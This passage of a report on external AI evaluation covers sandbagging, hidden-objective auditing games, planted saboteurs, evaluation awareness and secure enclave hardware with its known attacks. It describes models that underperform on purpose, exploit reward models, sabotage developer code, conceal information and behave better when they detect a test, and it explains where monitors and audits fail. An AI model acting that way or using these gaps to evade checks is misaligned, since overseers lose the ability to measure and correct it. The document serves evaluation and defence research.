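Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging is easier to remove than to detect, and they recommend that developers remove it routinely. This approach suits many safety claims. If a developer says that its model scores no more than five points above the previous one on laboratory troubleshooting, the evaluator can fine-tune the model on a worked example and measure again, without having to decide whether it had been holding back. Any ability the training adds raises the score, so the result errs on the side of caution. The method needs a correct answer to train on, which may not exist for open-ended research, and someone has to put an example from the evaluator's test, or something close to it, where the model can train on it.

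The sample was small, with one blue team and ten models, including those from an easier practice game. Both sandbaggers in the main game came from the same Llama model. A password lock may also be easier to break than underperformance that a model reasons its way into. Taylor and colleagues mention a more worrying possibility, that a model could perform well whenever it seems to be in training and go on underperforming elsewhere. But the red team made detection harder in one respect, by training its models directly to underperform without thinking about it, so the blue team could not catch them by reading their reasoning.

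### Hidden objectives and covert triggers

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden flaw. It had been trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training to teach it what people prefer. The researchers invented 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, trained Haiku on made-up documents describing them, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also began to exploit the other five, and even new ones that it read about mid-conversation, so it had apparently acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models. The researchers also trained it not to admit this aim.

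Three teams received the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the secret, after 1.5, 31 and 10 researcher-hours. The fourth team, whose members came from outside Anthropic, could only send prompts through an API. It spent more than 70 researcher-hours, identified fewer than 15% of the odd behaviours and never found their cause.

One of the successful teams never used the model's weights, which weakens the argument this result seems to offer for giving them to evaluators. The team wrote the opening words of the model's replies, let the model continue, and noticed that reward models and an "Oxford study" kept coming up. It was about to search the training data for those terms when a coincidence of invented names led it to the made-up documents that contained them. The fastest team did look inside the model, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations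 into features that people can often interpret. Within 90 minutes, it found a feature connected to the made-up documents. Marks and colleagues later showed that an ordinary search of the data by meaning would also have found these documents.

The three successful teams all had access to the training data, which made the job unusually easy because about one document in 10,000 described the biases in plain English. An objective that arises by accident might leave no such document. The game also used only one model, which every team could assume was flawed, so it did not measure false alarms. The result should still interest anyone negotiating access, because outside evaluators seldom get to search training data, and even the deepest access level, AL3, covers only a detailed description of it.

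Later work has automated the search. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that could chat with the same model, search its data and use interpretability tools. The agent solved the game in 13% of runs, and often failed because it stuck to an early idea. Pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a public copy of the flawed model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so researchers outside Anthropic can try their own methods on it.

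Testing a single flawed model can't show which tools work in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, planted by training on either sample conversations that showed the behaviour or documents that described it. Each model then received one of two kinds of training against confessing. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

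With only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the target then continued as plain text, outside the usual user and assistant format. Tools that read or altered activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker secrecy training, but made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. One of these tools, which pushed the activations in a direction associated with honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%.

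The agent caused some of the failures. It sometimes ignored good evidence that a tool had found, lost it among irrelevant results or failed to draw the right conclusion from it. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same tools. AuditBench also contains no benign models and allows a generous ten guesses, so these percentages don't measure how often an agent would wrongly flag a benign model.

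Sheshadri and colleagues class their best tool as black-box because it needs only text in and text out. However, it doesn't work in an ordinary chat window, where the user cannot drop the chat format or write the start of the model's reply. A developer could let outside evaluators do both without revealing the model's activations. Judging by AuditBench, this would help evaluators more than tools that use the model's internals.

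Some flaws appear only in particular circumstances. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, while mostly behaving normally elsewhere. They mixed these with two benign versions. An automated tool produced about 2,100 test conversations per model. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar part in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly.

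The automated tool alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It flagged incriminating conversations from all three, but its overall reports on the other two omitted those conversations, and its average scores hid them among thousands of less serious oddities. Bowman found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself. He did not need activations or gradients, although he could see the models' private reasoning.

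This was fairly easy because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. Treutlein and colleagues expect subtle underperformance to be much harder to catch. The trigger was also easy to guess, since an Anthropic auditor would test what a model does with Anthropic's code. An arbitrary phrase would be harder to guess. Cedar's password was such a phrase, but the blue team exposed Cedar without it because fine-tuning restored the missing ability. A backdoor that makes a model do something harmful leaves no such gap in its test scores, and none of these games tested whether a team could find the phrase that triggers one.

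*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* proposes comparing a fine-tuned model with the one it came from. One version of the method works on the weights and another on token probabilities. An outside evaluator could use either version only if the developer also gave access to the earlier model.

### Evaluation awareness

All of these tests assume that the model behaves during the test as it does elsewhere. O'Brien cites AISI results for Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It mentioned that it was being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An evaluator who relied on what the model wrote would have concluded that it recognized tests less often than its predecessor.

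Recognising a test does harm only if it changes what the model does. In their joint project on o3, Apollo Research and OpenAI measured this effect by counting covert actions, such as concealing relevant information from the user. When they removed remarks about being tested from o3's reasoning, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, according to Apollo Research. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

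Because the researchers edited the remarks directly, this is better evidence of cause than a correlation would be, and the effect was in the expected direction both times. An evaluator who relied on o3's behaviour in the cases where it had noticed the test would have underestimated its covert actions by nearly half. However, edited reasoning is not quite what the model would have written, and some of the change may come from the editing itself. The method also does not address awareness that is absent from the written reasoning.

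Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness of being tested in the activations of its Mythos Preview model, using probes trained on contrasting sets of prompts and a tool that turns activations into text. According to Apollo Research, these methods found such awareness at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. A newer activation-to-text tool, the natural language autoencoder, found unspoken signs 16% of the time. The two measurements may not cover the same conversations, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean that the newer tool is more sensitive.

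Nobody can say how many of those detections were false alarms, because there is no independent way to check whether Mythos Preview had recognised a test. The probes in the sandbagging game reacted to double negatives, and an awareness probe might react to anything that resembles an exam question. Anthropic has some evidence that the signals matter, since suppressing them in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 somewhat increased certain kinds of misbehaviour. But suppressing a signal can have side effects, as the honesty tool in AuditBench shows.

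Researchers could train a model to treat an arbitrary cue as proof that it is being tested and to behave better whenever the cue appears. Because they would know when the cue was present, they could check whether a probe detects it and how often the probe reacts when the cue is absent. As a next step, Treutlein and colleagues suggest using saboteurs that notice when they are being tested, but none of the games described here included one.

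Visible reasoning is becoming less useful. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they can better control what it shows when asked to. AISI does not think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet. In an update by Jack Lindsey the same month, Anthropic's interpretability team called translating activations into text tractable and said that such tools already underlie some monitors in production, but are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic built these tools and can use them on its own models without restriction, so an outside evaluator should not expect to do better with them.

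### What inside access adds

The case for access beyond prompts is strongest for claims about removed knowledge. With representation rerouting, prompts raised the score to 28% and attacks on the model itself raised it to 66%, a bigger difference than any tool made in AuditBench. Most of that benefit comes from fine-tuning, which belongs to the middle access level, AL2. An evaluator can fine-tune a model through an API without seeing its weights.

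Inside access reliably helped with suppressed capability only when it included fine-tuning. The blue team had all the model's weights but still did worse than chance in both phases, although training let it catch Cedar. Fine-tuning was good at bringing out an ability but poor at showing that a model had been hiding it. A claim about how well a model can perform is therefore much easier to test than a claim that it has never hidden an ability.

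Probes of a model's activations reveal information about evaluation awareness that its outputs do not, and editing the model's reasoning can show whether that awareness changes its behaviour. But no one has scored the probes against a known answer, so an evaluator could reasonably use them to question a good result, but not to certify one.

No method yet reliably finds hidden objectives in models trained to keep them secret. Training data made the biggest difference in the Marks game, but the team without it also lacked the weights and came from another organisation. AuditBench is the fairer comparison because it changed only the tools and kept the models and the investigator fixed. Its internal tools added little, and its best tool still failed in 42% of runs. An evaluator who reports finding no hidden objective should therefore also report how often the same method, with the same access,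 finds a planted one.

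## How a secure evaluation environment works

A secure evaluation environment runs the developer's model and the evaluator's tests together on a machine that neither party can inspect, and releases only the results both have agreed to share. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes broad academic agreement that such environments can support deeper scrutiny, but also a gap between what is possible and what is in use.

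The machine usually belongs to a cloud provider, which can read everything on an ordinary server. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), that includes the prompts, answers, weights and KV cache (intermediate results for the text so far). An enclave hides these from the provider. The developer and the evaluator also distrust each other, so the chip first has to prove which software it is running. Both parties then have to decide whether to trust that software with their material.

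### From the chip's key to a signed report

Trask and colleagues explain that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each processor, which uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine processor. Both parties must trust the manufacturer to protect the processor's secrets and its own certification keys, because anyone who obtained them could pass off an ordinary computer as an enclave.

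When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk. Intel's and NVIDIA's protections together cover the main processor, the GPU (the chip that does most of a model's arithmetic), the GPU's memory and the links between them. Both parties must trust the manufacturers' encryption. Recent attacks have shown that they must also trust anyone who can physically reach the machine. Some AI chips lack this kind of protection. Google's TPUs did not support it as of October 2025, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, so a developer that uses TPUs may have to adapt its model to other hardware for the test.

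Encryption doesn't protect the data if the software inside the enclave leaks it. If that software included a remote-login program, for example, an administrator could log in and change the code after everyone had checked it. The enclave's operating system therefore has remote login, keyboard and screen disabled, and its programs can send out little or nothing. To prove which software is running, each layer computes a hash of the next one before starting it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one character of the file changes. The chain runs from the firmware that starts the machine, through the operating system, to the program that conducts the test. A flaw in any layer can undermine the rest, so both parties depend on the people who wrote each one.

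The chip signs these hashes with its private key to produce the attestation report, which the cloud provider cannot forge without that key. The report also contains a public key that the enclave generated when it started. Each party can use this public key to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside that enclave.

A hash shows only that the software is some fixed program. To learn which program, the parties need a reproducible build, where anyone who compiles the published source code gets exactly the same file and therefore the same hash. The parties can compile the code themselves or rely on someone they trust, and a single honest person who gets a different hash can expose a substitution. The lowest layers of Intel's and AMD's systems are closed, so the parties have to trust the manufacturer for those. Because every customer gets the same closed layers, a cloud provider could hardly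 use them to target one evaluator. Somebody also has to read the open code carefully. *Confidential Computing Transparency* (2024) notes that researchers have found serious vulnerabilities in open-source software, although public scrutiny usually uncovers them sooner.

### Loading the model and running the test

The developer and the evaluator each ask the enclave for a report before sending it anything. Each request includes a random number that must appear in the reply, so nobody can present an old report as a new one. Each party then checks the manufacturer's signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expects, and neither has to accept the other's verdict. If they use an outside service for these checks, they have to trust that service too. The Gemini pilot used Google's service, although Google also owned the model and the cloud. NCC Group (2025), which assessed the security of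 the same cloud product, describes a version that works with Intel's separate verification service. If Intel made the processor, both parties already have to trust it, so using its service would not add another company to trust.

If the hashes match, the developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the prompts over encrypted connections. Each party still relies on its own staff to prepare this material safely. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, on running models inside enclaves, lists components that need design principles, including the procedure for delivering the model and the environment for building the enclave's software.

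The attestation report identifies the software but not necessarily the weights, which are loaded after the chip has signed the report. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, write that auditors "know they're testing the correct weights". For that to be true, the enclave's software must also hash the weights as it loads them and attach the hash to the results, and the developer must show that its customers get weights with the same hash. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a public registry of signed results, where users could check that they are using an audited system. For that check to work, the developer's public service would also have to prove which weights it was running.

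During the run, whoever rented the enclave can turn it off but has no other special control over it. The cloud provider can also cut its power. A developer who expected a bad result could therefore stop the test, so the parties should agree beforehand on how to report an interrupted run.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a system in which the enclave signs each result before releasing it, and a log outside the enclave shows any later tampering. A safety evaluation could work the same way. The signature stops anyone from altering the result on its way out, but a badly designed test would still produce a misleading result. The parties also decide in advance who receives what. In the Gemini pilot, staff of AVERI, the auditing organisation, decrypted and graded the model's answers, which means the enclave released far more than a final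 score.

At shutdown, the chip destroys the memory key, which leaves anything still in memory unreadable. The disk keys existed only in that protected memory, so the encrypted files become unreadable too. Both parties have to trust that the chip does this and that the software they approved did not send a copy elsewhere.

### Approving code that neither side will show

Suppose two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They could both read a short program that compares two numbers, check that an enclave is running it, and send it their balances. Trask and colleagues use this standard example to show why AI evaluation is harder. The developer's inference code, which runs the model, and the evaluator's scoring code can both contain secrets, so each side has to approve a program that the other doesn't want to show in full.

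The Gemini pilot handled this with PySyft, a program from the OpenMined Foundation. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the program as organising the submission, approval and execution of each party's confidential code and material. Each party can first upload a mock asset, a fake in the same format as the real asset. A mock model might answer every prompt with nonsense, and a mock benchmark might contain three harmless questions. The other party downloads the mock and uses it to write and debug its own code. The parties can skip this step if the model uses a standard API.

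Each party then uploads its real code with the sensitive parts blacked out. A second tool, syft-restrict, confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on a list of permitted operations (an allow-list). The list could include adding two arrays of numbers, but not opening a network connection. Even a secret architecture is built from public elementary operations, and if none of these can send data out of the enclave, neither can the hidden code. The enclave runs the code only when both parties have approved it. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an earlier rehearsal, with a public model and public questions, in which each party could approve or deny every computation. With Gemini, AVERI accepted some Google code that was neither open to inspection nor limited to the allow-list.

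An allow-list is better at preventing leaks than at preventing cheating. A program made only of permitted arithmetic could still recognise prompts that look like a test and answer them more carefully, since a classifier is just arithmetic. The evaluator could send some harmless prompts to both the enclave and the public service and compare the answers, but this would not catch code that reacts only to hazardous prompts. Hidden scoring code could also cheat the model's developer by encoding parts of the weights in the scores it is allowed to report. To prevent that, someone has to control what the scores contain as well as which functions the code calls.

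### An interface to the model's internals

The Gemini pilot needed only prompts and answers. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, proposes a way to examine a model's internals as well. It is meant for claims that are hard to check from outputs alone, such as those about suppressed abilities or poorly removed hazardous knowledge. The design puts the model in an enclave and adds two layers. An "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" gives the evaluator internal signals without the weights, and an egress pipeline limits what the evaluator can take away. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, sets out a similar architecture in a white paper. McCann-Sayles and Verma, who summarise the white paper, work at Tinfoil, which supplied the enclaves for Pour Demain's tests and sells them commercially.

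A design like this has to guard against a dishonest evaluator or developer as well as a dishonest cloud provider. *INTCC* (2026) analyses enclaves that accept new instructions after they have started, and the three kinds of distrust in its threat model apply fairly directly to AI evaluation. The cloud provider controls all the software outside the enclave and may try to read or alter what happens inside. The party sending instructions (here the evaluator) may misuse an interface it is authorised to use. The party checking those instructions (here the developer) may steal the methods it is checking. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* has its own formal threat model and offers three ways to deploy the system, each distributing trust differently, in the hope that more developers will find one they can accept.

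Encryption deals only with the cloud provider. What the evaluator can do depends on which operations the interface offers, and McCann-Sayles and Verma list four:

- **Activation capture** copies the activations at chosen layers, for instance to train a probe.
- **Representation steering** alters the activations, for instance to suppress a signal linked to test awareness.
- **Expert-routing analysis** applies to models that send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. It records which experts the model used, so an evaluator could check whether hazardous questions activate a group that is otherwise idle.
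- **Input gradients** can guide a search for the phrase that sets off a backdoor.

None of these operations changes the weights, so the list excludes fine-tuning. This is a serious omission, because fine-tuning worked well in the experiments on planted flaws. An enclave could in principle allow it, since the altered weights would stay inside and disappear at shutdown. Fine-tuning would need more memory, and the developer would have to permit training on examples it could not see.

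*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes the enclave technology as ready for production but says someone still has to build and test the interface. Pour Demain has made a start by running AISI's open-source tool vllm-lens on an open model inside an enclave. The run took about a third longer than it did without the enclave.

### What may leave

OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026) gives the general rule for egress, which is that only approved and signed results leave the environment. The parties still have to decide what to approve. They could limit the amount of data released, and a worked example shows why this helps and where it fails.

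A model with 744 billion parameters, each stored in one byte (8 bits), has 744 GB of weights. If it has 80 layers, each producing 8,192 two-byte activations per token, capturing all the activations yields 80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 MB, per token. The table compares this with smaller outputs. The expert-routing row assumes that the model routes each token to 8 of 256 experts at every layer and that each choice takes one byte to record.

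| What leaves the enclave | Per token | Per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from all 80 layers | 1.3 MB | 1.3 TB |
| Activations from one layer | 16 KB | 16 GB |
| Choice of experts at every layer | 640 bytes | 640 MB |
| One probe score | 4 bytes | 4 MB |

The raw activations for a million tokens take up more space than the model. If the evaluator runs its probe inside the enclave and exports only the scores, the output shrinks by a factor of more than 300,000. Limiting the output to 4 MB per run also makes it very hard to steal the weights by hiding them in the scores. At one byte per weight, a single run could carry 4 million of the model's 744 billion weights, so copying them all would take 186,000 runs.

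Data size is a much weaker guide to whether other secrets are exposed. A terabyte of activations does not contain the weights, and much of it may be redundant, but activations from two neighbouring layers show the input and output of one part of the model, which could help a rival imitate that part.

A small output can also reveal something valuable. In a typical language model, the final layer multiplies the last activations, *h*, by a fixed matrix, *W*, to produce the logits, *z* = *Wh*. If *h* has 8,192 entries, the logits can vary in at most 8,192 independent directions, however many tokens the vocabulary contains. Someone who collects enough logits can count those directions to learn the model's width, a number that fits in two bytes. Researchers have used the output probabilities of commercial models to recover this width and much of the final layer. A cap on the number of bytes would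 restrict the width no more than any less sensitive two-byte output.

The same cap protects the evaluator even less. A secret test of 1,000 prompts, each 100 tokens long, takes up roughly 400 KB as plain text, so the 4 MB of scores could hold ten copies of it. The developer should therefore receive far less data than the evaluator. If the developer learns only how many of the 1,000 prompts the model failed, it gets at most log₂ 1,001, or about 10, bits of information.

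Useful egress rules specify the content, precision and recipient of each output as well as its size. Rounding scores leaves less room to hide data in them, but it can also obscure small effects that the evaluator wants to measure. The limits also have to cover the combined output of all runs, or an evaluator could use many small requests to collect information that the rules would forbid in a single request. Some risk would remain, since nobody can list in advance every way to combine permitted outputs.

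### Attacks on the hardware

All of this assumes that the enclave protects the secrets inside it, but since 2025 researchers have repeatedly shown that someone with physical access can extract them. KU Leuven announced an attack called Battering RAM, which its researchers developed with the University of Birmingham. Intel describes another, WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a later attack by researchers at the same two American universities on servers with the newer DDR5 memory.

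| Attack | What it broke | Equipment | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | On Intel, the attacker could read and change an enclave's data; on AMD, plant undetected backdoors | Custom module costing under €50 | Limited physical access to the motherboard |
| WireTap | Secrecy of Intel enclaves, including the keys behind attestation | Device attached to the memory connection | Direct physical access |
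| TEE.fail | Secrecy of keys in Intel and AMD enclaves; reliability of attestation | Second-hand parts costing under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the operating system |

TEE.fail matters most for AI evaluation because a dishonest host could use such an attack to read every prompt without the evaluator's checks detecting it. Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine, which let them sign false reports for unprotected software. They also passed NVIDIA's check by presenting a report from a different computer.

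Intel, AMD and Arm told the Battering RAM researchers that physical attacks were outside the scope of what their products are meant to stop, according to The Hacker News (2025). Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps to that position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigations. Intel has also indicated that an update cannot change how its current processors encrypt memory, so owners should not expect a fix.

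The TEE.fail attack defeated the type of Intel enclave that the Gemini pilot used, and it needed no help from Intel or AMD. Trask and colleagues therefore overstate the protection when they write that a cloud provider could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory, and that it would have to collude with the chip's manufacturer to break the guarantees. Nobody has suggested that Google attacked its own servers, but the evaluators were relying on Google's conduct as well as on the chip.

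Physical security therefore has to come from the building and the people who run it. Chuang and colleagues describe two partial remedies that some enclave users are already adopting. One lets users check that a machine is in a secure data centre, and the other accepts only particular processors known to be in secure places. Both require the parties to trust whoever guards the site. Trusting a guarded site may be easier than trusting a rival with the weights or a developer with the test. Newer hardware may not remove the need for a guarded site, since in September 2026 The Hacker News (2026) reported DDRop, another hardware attack on Intel's and AMD's memory protection.

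Some attacks need no equipment. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, a software flaw that let a malicious host read and change protected memory on AMD machines and forge attestation reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. Manufacturers can often fix software flaws. AMD released fixes dated August 12, 2026 for two other weaknesses, Mior and Skyfall, but planned to give server makers the platform firmware only in November and December. An evaluator can refuse to use a machine whose attestation report shows outdated firmware, but this check is unreliable if the flaw lets the host forge the report.

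A host may also learn about secret data without breaking the encryption. AMD's *TDXRay* describes research in which the host traced which parts of memory an Intel enclave was using. The pattern of memory use can reveal information if it depends on the secret data, as it might when a program looks up the words of a prompt in a table. AMD considers such attacks on its own chips out of scope too, and recommends writing software whose timing does not depend on secrets.

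The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, notes that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but concludes that it still adds significant protection alongside other defences. That seems right for AI evaluation. An enclave makes it much harder for the host's staff to read prompts by accident or out of curiosity, which contracts alone do little to prevent. It offers weaker protection against a determined host who physically tampers with the hardware.

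### Cryptographic alternatives

Some cryptographic methods do not depend on a chip's secrets. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer could prove that a model with a particular hash produced a particular answer, without revealing the weights. However, the developer usually needs to see the prompt to construct the proof, so the method would be better suited to checking a claim about which weights are in use than to running a test with secret questions.

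Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data. The evaluator would encrypt its prompts, the developer would run the model on them without being able to read them, and the evaluator would decrypt the answers. This could protect both the prompts and the weights, but it is much slower than ordinary computation, so it is impractical for a long test of a very large model. It also would not prove on its own that the developer had used the right model.

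*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback "if and when they mature". Its main plan is to record network traffic, have the operator commit to the records, and check random samples on machines with no outside connection. Small, simple devices handle the most sensitive jobs, such as hashing and comparing, so the two sides don't need to agree on a complex chip they both trust. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also raises the possibility of a separate security component outside the AI chip. These ideas may become more attractive if attacks on enclaves continue, but a pilot that must soon run a large model on secret prompts will probably need enclaves.

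### Room for exploratory research

A fixed interface suits tests designed in advance, but researchers looking for unknown faults choose each new experiment by following up odd results. The fastest team in the hidden-objectives game, for instance, found the model's hidden objective by investigating an unexpected feature in its activations. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that overly restrictive terms could prevent evaluators from pursuing such findings.

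Even with a fixed set of operations, researchers could still choose their own questions. They could capture activations for any prompt, use them to compute a direction, steer the model along it, and choose the next prompt after reading the answer. The egress limit would also constrain researchers less if they did the analysis inside the enclave. A team could train its own interpretability tool on the full 1.3 TB of activations and export only the few findings it wanted to report.

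Slow approval is probably a bigger problem. Trask and colleagues already regard legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, ahead of computing power, and their pilot did not involve open-ended research. A researcher who has twenty ideas in a day cannot wait for the developer's staff to review each one. The enclave could automatically approve code that uses only permitted operations and stays within the remaining egress limit. *INTCC* addresses this kind of work, in which new actions arrive after launch and the people checking them must not see the code. Security would depend more on the allow-list under automatic approval, since no human would be checking for unusual combinations of permitted steps.

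A secure environment would still not support some research, such as reading the weights directly or using an operation that nobody had thought to include. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes placing evaluators inside the company, with the same access as senior staff who do similar work, and using logs and anomaly detection to guard against misuse. Evaluators would have more freedom but would find it harder to hide their methods from the developer. The two approaches could be combined, with embedded researchers looking for suspicious behaviour and a separate team then testing for it in an enclave, using prompts that the developer had never seen.

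## Trials between organisations and on test hardware

Several groups have run AI evaluations in enclaves or under similar controls. Some were bench tests, in which one team acted as both developer and evaluator to measure speed and cost. Others were trials between organisations, in which each party brought its own material and had to agree to what the other wanted to run. The bench tests were more technically advanced, but they used open models, whose weights did not need protection.

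### A prototype on ordinary processors

*Attestable Audits* describes a prototype built at the University of Cambridge. It ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which protect a computer's main processor and memory but not a GPU. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and compressed each weight to four bits to save memory. They sent the model 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies.

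The table compares the compressed model running in the enclave with the same model running on four processor cores without an enclave, and with an uncompressed version running on a GPU.

| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
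| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave itself made the model only about 10% slower. It doubled the cost, mainly because the researchers had to rent a larger machine to get four usable cores. Almost all the slowdown came from running without a GPU. At 1.84 tokens per second, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours, compared with about eight minutes on the GPU.

The enclave in the *Attestable Audits* prototype cost about 48 times as much as GPU inference and took about 110 times as long. *Attestable Audits* reports a cost ratio of 21.7, but that figure matches the processor without an enclave ($2.61 against $0.12 for the GPU). The researchers expected enclaves that include a GPU to remove most of this overhead, and later tests confirmed this.

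The enclave had no clear effect on the answers, since the small differences between the first two columns could easily come from random variation. The gap of more than seven points between the enclave and the GPU is a bigger problem, which the researchers attribute to the compression and to a difference in how much text the model could take in at once. A developer who had to compress a model to fit it into an enclave would therefore be testing a slightly different model from the one its customers use.

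The design deals with part of this problem. The enclave can compress the model itself and sign the hashes of both versions, which proves that the small model came from the large one. Someone would still have to compare the two on ordinary prompts to check that they behave alike.

### Interpretability tools on a very large model

Pour Demain's 2026 test used GPU enclaves and a model almost a hundred times larger. The model, GLM-5.1, is open and has about 744 billion parameters. It ran on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs with AISI's vllm-lens, which copies the model's activations as each layer runs. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company supplied the enclaves, report that the enclave added 33 to 38% to the test's running time, compared with 5 to 7% in ordinary use.

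The paper's text gives the whole 33–38% range for GLM-5.1, but its table lists 33.4% for that model with the tools and 6.7% without. The 38.3% at the top of the range apparently comes from a second, unnamed model, which had an overhead of 11.1% in ordinary use. The paper gives running times only for what seems to be this second model.

| | Without enclave | With enclave | Added by enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
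| Fast mode, no tools | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Slow mode, no tools | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Slow mode with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

The two modes differ in how the main processor sends instructions to the GPU. Producing one token takes hundreds of operations. In slow mode, the processor sends them one by one. In fast mode, it records the whole sequence once, then replays it on the GPU with a single instruction per token.

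vllm-lens works by inserting small pieces of Python code between the model's layers. Python runs on the main processor, so a replay that happens entirely on the GPU skips it. To see any activations, the evaluator has to turn the recording off and use slow mode.

An enclave makes slow mode even slower. The GPU still does its arithmetic at full speed, but all data passing between the processor and the GPU must be encrypted and sent through a shared area of memory. This happens a few times per token in fast mode and hundreds of times in slow mode. The middle row of the table confirms this explanation, because slow mode produced most of the extra overhead even without vllm-lens.

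The percentages understate the slowdown an evaluator would face, since they compare each mode only with itself. Going from fast mode outside the enclave to vllm-lens inside it increased the second model's time from 0.445 to 2.168 seconds, almost fivefold. Most of that increase comes from slow mode and would occur on an unprotected machine too. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest keeping only the layers under study in slow mode and replaying the rest. For an evaluator who rents eight GPUs by the hour, this would probably save more than any improvement in the encryption.

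Pour Demain also demonstrated the access controls it had proposed in its white paper. Because the model was open, no developer could object to a request for activations or dispute how many could be exported.

### Why overhead figures vary

Two weeks after that account, Verma and Drean (2026) published a broader set of measurements from the same company in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* They tested two generations of NVIDIA hardware, Hopper (which includes the H100 and H200) and the newer Blackwell. On Blackwell, the enclave increased the delay between tokens by about 1% to more than 100%.

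Much of the variation came from the software that ran the model. Two programs that NVIDIA had adapted for enclaves avoided many of the delays. vLLM, a popular program without those changes, was more than twice as slow when it handled few requests at once and about 30% slower when it handled many. The slowdown was smaller with many requests because a busy GPU spreads the delay from each crossing over more work.

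An evaluator can therefore run a fixed set of 1,000 prompts with fairly little overhead by sending them in large batches. The overhead per prompt would be highest for a researcher who sends one prompt, reads the answer and then thinks of another, although a delay of a fraction of a second hardly matters to someone who is reading.

These results also limit what planners can infer from the lower published figures. The 5 to 7% figure applies to well-loaded servers. The Gemini pilot's technical report cites an overhead of less than 5% from a 2023 NVIDIA article, but Trask and colleagues did not measure it themselves.

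Fine-tuning recovered hidden abilities better than any other method in the experiments on planted flaws. Verma and Drean show that fine-tuning is practical inside an enclave. They measured how much training the machines completed in a given time.

| Model and hardware | Training all weights | Training a small set of added weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, eight H200s | 18.0% less | 32.3% less |
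| Llama 3.3 70B, eight B300s (Blackwell) | 21.0% less | 29.7% less |

The less compute-intensive method slows down more because it does less arithmetic for the same amount of communication. Even a 32.3% loss of speed makes a run only about 48% longer. The attacks on unlearned models needed no more than 16 training steps, so an evaluator might wait only a few minutes longer. Loading the weights also takes longer. On Blackwell, the usual fast route from processor to GPU slowed from 55.7 GB per second to between 4 and 11, so loading 744 GB would take one to three minutes instead of 13 seconds.

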